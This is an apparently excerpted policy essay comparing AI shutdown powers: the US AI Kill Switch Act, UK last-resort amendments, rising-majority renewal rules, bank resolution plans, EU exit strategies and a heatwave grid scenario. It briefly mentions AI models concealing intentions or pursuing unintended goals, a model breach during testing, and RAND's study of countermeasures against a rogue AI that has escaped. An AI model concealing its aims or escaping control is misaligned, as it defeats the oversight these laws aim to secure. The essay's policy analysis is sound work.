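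Once the homeland security secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred, the secretary can order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", up to a complete shutdown. The secretary must first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company must then preserve the model's weights, tell users about the order where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department would check compliance itself and report to Congress.

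A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill does not specify whether the court could suspend the order during its review, so the court would probably keep its usual power to do so. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for violating the rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

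When it writes the rules, the department must consider measures milder than a shutdown, and whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Instead of shutting a model down, a supplier might slow it, disable one of its abilities, or move an operation that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, describes similar measures and proposes that developers agree with their customers in advance on what the developers may do to a model in an emergency.

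The department could consider all of this without requiring any of it. The bill does not require hospitals or grid operators to have a backup system. It also does not explicitly require the secretary to weigh the disruption an emergency order would cause, since the order must be proportionate only to the incident.

The bill sets no end date for an order and no test for allowing the system back into service. It may also not cover the kind of event that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

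### Could a government abuse the power?

Rep. Ted Lieu told CNBC that Congress needed to pass the AI Kill Switch Act in 2026 because advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The advocacy group ARI endorsed the bill as a commonsense safeguard (MacKenzie, *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*).

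However, a government could use the power to punish a company it dislikes. This is a realistic worry in the United States, where a federal judge found in August 2026 that officials had illegally retaliated against Anthropic. Under the bill, the same secretary would decide whether an incident had occurred, issue the order and rule on the company's request to reconsider it. The definition of an incident also leaves a lot of room for judgement. Developers do not fully understand how their models work, so an official who wanted to find a concealed "intention" could probably find something that looked like one.

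Supporters of the bill can reply that officials already have less accountable ways to stop a model. The letter that suspended Fable 5 in June 2026 gave Anthropic no details of the danger, whereas the bill would require a formal finding and an explanation to Congress. This is a good reason to prefer the bill's procedure, but officials could still use export controls if the bill passed.

The bill also has no exception for military systems, so it could require suppliers to retain a capability that NSPM-11 directs agencies to keep out of systems the armed forces depend on.

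By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends in early January. If that fails, its supporters will have to reintroduce it, though by then Lieu will have joined the leadership of a Democratic-majority House.

### Britain's last-resort powers

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed adding similar powers to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services and their suppliers. The campaign group ControlAI, which worked on the proposal, reports in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that more than ten MPs from several parties supported it. Sobel argued that superintelligent AI outside human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike.

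Alex Sobel's amendment in the UK Parliament would allow regulations that give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres and the AI systems they run. The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had contributed to a security or operational failure in certain important computer networks. The failure would also have to pose a catastrophic risk, which includes a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services. The Secretary of State could therefore act before anyone had died, whereas the American bill's test for unintended harm requires ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

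Two members of the House of Lords, Tim Clement-Jones and Beeban Kidron, tabled a revised version, printed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). It would place duties on companies that deploy AI on a large scale as well as on data centres. They would have to:

- install the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown;
- keep a secure channel open for the government's instructions;
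- hold regular emergency exercises;
- report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before they resume operations.

Failing to meet these requirements would be a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The Secretary of State would have to explain a shutdown to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each house, but the shutdown would not need either house's approval. If officials enforced the rules by closing premises or turning off systems, the company could ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or award compensation. The proposal does not expressly give companies the same right against the original shutdown order, though they could probably seek ordinary judicial review.

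The exercises are the proposal's main advantage over the American bill, because they would show whether a company could carry out an order. But no hospital or grid operator would have to practise working without the system. Written evidence on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, submitted to UK Parliament, warned that many organisations have never tested their continuity plans from end to end, particularly for losing a supplier's support. Kidron herself had complained in January about AI in infrastructure that the state "can neither inspect nor exit", as Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) records. A shutdown power lets the state stop such a system, but to exit it the state also needs a replacement.

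### Why ministers refused

Members of the Lords described the power as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, 2026). The government rejected it in September, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if people elsewhere could still use it or develop something similar (*UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, Slashdot, 2026, citing the BBC). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, understood the decision and thought that one country's switch would be largely ineffective without suppliers' cooperation (*Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence*, in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, 2026).

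The government's argument is convincing if the danger comes from abroad. If criminals in another country use a model to attack British hospitals, switching off British data centres will not stop them. The argument is much weaker when a British service depends on the faulty system. If a model is writing bad schedules for a British control room, stopping its use there ends the danger to that control room, even if everyone else keeps using it.

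Models with public weights are even harder to shut down, because no government can recall every copy. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND examined extreme measures against an AI system that had spread around the world, including disabling electronics with nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, shutting down the internet, and releasing another AI system to hunt the rogue one. He concluded that such measures might not work and could do enormous damage. Shutdown laws therefore offer little protection once a dangerous model has escaped, but an operator can still switch off its own copy of an ordinary model.

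A shutdown power in one country can also make people elsewhere less willing to use its AI. The June 2026 suspension cut off Fable 5's users worldwide, and people outside the United States, such as patients in a British hospital, have no vote on who runs the US Department of Homeland Security. Customers who fear another suspension might choose models they can download or suppliers in other countries, which would put more AI beyond the American government's reach. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the related argument that British firms need to rely less on foreign technology whether or not Britain has a switch.

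Defenders of the American bill could answer that foreign customers already face this risk, and that published grounds for a shutdown are more reassuring than a private letter. But the bill does not guarantee users any warning before an order takes effect, or require the secretary to consider the effect on other countries.

The House of Commons passed the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 16 June without Sobel's proposal, and a Lords committee began examining the bill on 1 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported that ministers were exploring narrower powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security.

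On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent more of them. Smith (2026) objects in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that a major vote on the bill was due on 24 November.

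### Making an emergency harder to renew

Neither proposal sets a date on which a shutdown order ends. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed limits on emergency powers in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), which was mainly about detaining suspects after a terrorist attack. The executive could act alone for only a week or two, until the legislature could vote. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two-month extension would need 60 percent of the vote, the one after that 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent.

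The rule would do little to restrain a government at the start of a crisis. In October 2001 the USA PATRIOT Act passed the Senate by 98 votes to 1 and the House by 357 to 66, so it would have met the 80 percent requirement. But four years later the House voted 251 to 174, or 59 percent, to make most of the act's expiring provisions permanent. A rising threshold therefore has more effect as agreement fades, which is roughly when an emergency power most needs reconsidering.

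South Africa's constitution contains a milder version. A state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, which takes a majority of members the first time and 60 percent after that. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law. A minister could extend that by a month at a time, and it lasted just over two years. The government may have had reasons other than the looser rules for its choice, since a state of disaster does not allow it to suspend constitutional rights. Even so, the case shows that a strict rule for one emergency power achieves little if officials can use another with looser rules.

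With AI, the rule's effect would depend on which decision officials have to renew. A growing minority could force the removal of a faulty system if the rule applied to the waiver that kept it running, but could force a dangerous system back on if the rule applied to a shutdown order. The rule therefore seems better suited to waivers, provided there is a working fallback. Without one, the minority might have to choose between renewing a waiver it opposed and causing a blackout.

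A legislature could not vote on every AI tool, but a regulator could use a similar rule. A five-member commission might need three votes for the first waiver, four for the second and all five after that. One commissioner could then end a useful waiver, which may be too much power for one person. But the rule would have made a difference at the Campbell coal plant, where a single official renewed an emergency order six times.

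### Planning the exit first

Bank regulators have tried to make failing banks easier to close by requiring banks to plan for failure while they are still healthy. Since the financial crisis of 2008, American law has required the largest banks to write resolution plans, often called living wills, for going through bankruptcy quickly without bringing down the financial system. If the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly find a plan inadequate, they can restrict the bank's growth or require it to hold more capital, and can eventually make it sell parts of its business.

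The two agencies have used these powers. In April 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight largest American banks. Wells Fargo did not fix all the problems in time, so in December the agencies barred it from setting up new foreign banking businesses or buying non-bank companies until it did. A similar rule for AI could bar a grid operator from extending a scheduling tool to more regions until the operator has a credible plan for removing the tool.

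Officials may still decline to use a plan when the crisis comes. Credit Suisse had a resolution plan when it nearly collapsed in March 2023, but the Swiss government arranged for UBS to buy it instead. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, later concluded that the authorities could have carried out the plan. Switzerland's finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, had judged that using it was legally possible but would do considerable economic damage.

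Bank resolution has worked better when a buyer was available. In June 2017, European authorities seized Spain's Banco Popular and sold it overnight to Santander for one euro, and its branches opened the next morning. The American military's replacement of Claude was similar, because rival models could take over the work. Neither case is good evidence of what happens when no replacement is available.

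The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, comes closer to what an AI user would need. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have an exit strategy for any computing service they buy that supports a critical or important function. The firm must be able to leave the service without disrupting its business or harming its customers. It must identify an alternative, which can be another supplier or its own staff, and must test its exit plan and review it periodically. Its contract must require the supplier to continue the service during a transition period.

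The Act also contains a shutdown power. If a supplier that the EU has designated as critical fails to address serious risks, national regulators can, as a last resort, require financial firms to suspend their use of its service or end their contracts. Firms should have time to carry out their exit plans first. A regulator can therefore stop one firm's use of a service without switching it off for the supplier's other customers.

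This is the only one of these designs that combines a power to stop a service with a duty on its users to prepare. Its main weakness is speed, because an exit plan that relies on months of continued service is of little help if the service suddenly becomes dangerous. Firms may also meet the testing requirement by discussing the plan without ever running the alternative. The Act applies only to finance. Britain's bill would regulate some companies that control large flows of electricity to and from smart appliances, as Westminster Brief records, but their new duties concern network security.

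### Deciding before the crisis

An organisation can also avoid a debate during an emergency by agreeing beforehand on what will trigger a shutdown. American stock exchanges do this with automatic trading halts. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, trading normally stops for 15 minutes. A 13 percent fall can trigger another pause, and a 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. The 7 percent halt took effect four times in March 2020, and no official had to decide whether the fall was serious enough.

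RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), by Elika Somani and colleagues, also emphasises decisions made in advance. It divides the response to losing control of an AI system into detecting the problem, escalating it to people who can act, and containing it, and recommends that governments and developers agree on shared definitions and escalation procedures before an incident. The officials in the European tabletop exercises had no agreed definition of a crisis.

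Share prices are much easier to measure than concealment or loss of control. A threshold for an AI system could miss an unfamiliar fault or shut the system down for a harmless one. An organisation might therefore use automatic triggers for things it can measure, such as forecast errors, and give a named person the authority to act on everything else.

The electricity industry's experience suggests that the person with authority to shut down a critical AI also needs protection. On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that an Ohio utility could probably have prevented it by cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, but nobody did so in time. The utility's alarm software had failed that afternoon without control room staff realising, so they did not know how serious the situation was.

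The official American and Canadian inquiry recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation if they cut off customers under approved guidelines. An engineer who switches off an AI tool faces a similar problem, because the harm from a mistaken shutdown is obvious, but nobody can prove that a correct one prevented a blackout.

An independent decision-maker, such as a regulator that does not use the tool, would have less reason to excuse the tool's faults. But a regulator would also know less about what would happen if the tool were shut down, and would probably take longer to act. One solution is to let the control room stop the tool at any time, but require the regulator's agreement before the operator can restart it or keep using it under a waiver.

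### A faulty scheduling tool during a heatwave

Suppose a state governor has declared a heat emergency, and the temperature will reach 43°C in two days. An engineer at the grid operator discovers that its AI scheduling tool badly underestimates evening demand above 41°C, so it will leave too few power stations in reserve. The tool has not caused a blackout yet. Its supplier hosts the underlying model and serves 40 other utilities. The operator has been using the tool under a waiver because nobody finished testing it.

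| Design | Who decides | Does the decider depend on the tool? | What runs instead | When the order or waiver ends | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | Not directly | Not specified | No end date | Supplier, through the secretary or the D.C. Circuit |
| British last-resort powers | Secretary of State | Not directly, but would face blame for a blackout | Not specified | No fixed date; supplier must complete a review before resuming | Supplier, in the High Court |
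| Rising majorities for a waiver | An official, then a legislature or commission | Possibly | Not specified | After a week or two, then every few months | Any group large enough to block renewal |
| Exit plan on the EU model | Operator, or a regulator as a last resort | The operator does; the regulator does not | A tested alternative | No fixed date | Operator, in court, if the regulator orders the exit |
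| Threshold agreed in advance | Control-room supervisor | Yes | The method named in the procedure | When agreed conditions for restarting are met | Managers or the regulator, afterwards |

The American bill would probably not help here. A system that underestimates demand is neither hiding something nor pursuing an unintended goal, so its mistake would become a covered incident only after it had killed ten people or caused $100 million in damage. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over AI systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text requires an incident to have occurred first. If the secretary could act, an order against this operator's account would be better than one against the model, because the latter might leave 40 other utilities without their schedules during the same heatwave.

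The British test fits the case better because ministers could act on a reasonable likelihood of a large blackout. But they would still have to ask the operator what would happen without the tool, and it could not answer reliably if its engineers had not scheduled by hand for two years.

A wrong shutdown could also kill people, since air conditioning protects the old and the sick in a heatwave. Suppose that leaving a faulty tool running would do 20 units of damage, and that switching it off would do 2 units if the engineers have practised and 12 if they have not. If *p* is the probability that the fault is real, switching the tool off is the better choice when 20*p* is greater than the damage from switching it off. The probability of a fault would therefore have to be above 10 percent with practised engineers and above 60 percent without them.

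Opponents of shutdown powers are therefore right that the order can do more harm than the fault. But the same calculation shows that preparation makes a mistaken order much less harmful, so officials can act on weaker evidence. A law that lets a minister shut down a system but leaves the engineers without practice does not change these numbers.

The operator also has options short of switching the tool off. The engineers know when the fault appears, so they could keep the tool's schedules for the night and morning and write the evening schedule themselves. They could also keep extra power stations ready whenever the temperature passes 41°C. Either step would be cheaper than a full shutdown if they have understood the fault correctly. If they have misunderstood it, the tool might also be wrong at other times of day, and partial measures would give them false confidence.

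A threshold based on past errors would not catch this fault, because the tool has not yet made the error. The supervisor would need the authority to act on the engineer's warning alone. An exit plan would help if the operator had tested it in hot weather, but a test on a mild April day would be little evidence that it works on an evening at 43°C.

Ackerman's rule would not affect the first few days, since an official could approve the waiver before any vote. It would matter in the autumn, when the operator asked to keep the tool for another winter. The waiver should also end in mild weather, when a difficult changeover would do less damage. Germany's extension for its last reactors ended in April, after winter demand for electricity had passed. A one-year waiver starting at the declaration of a heat emergency would expire the next summer, when officials would have the most reason to renew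 it.
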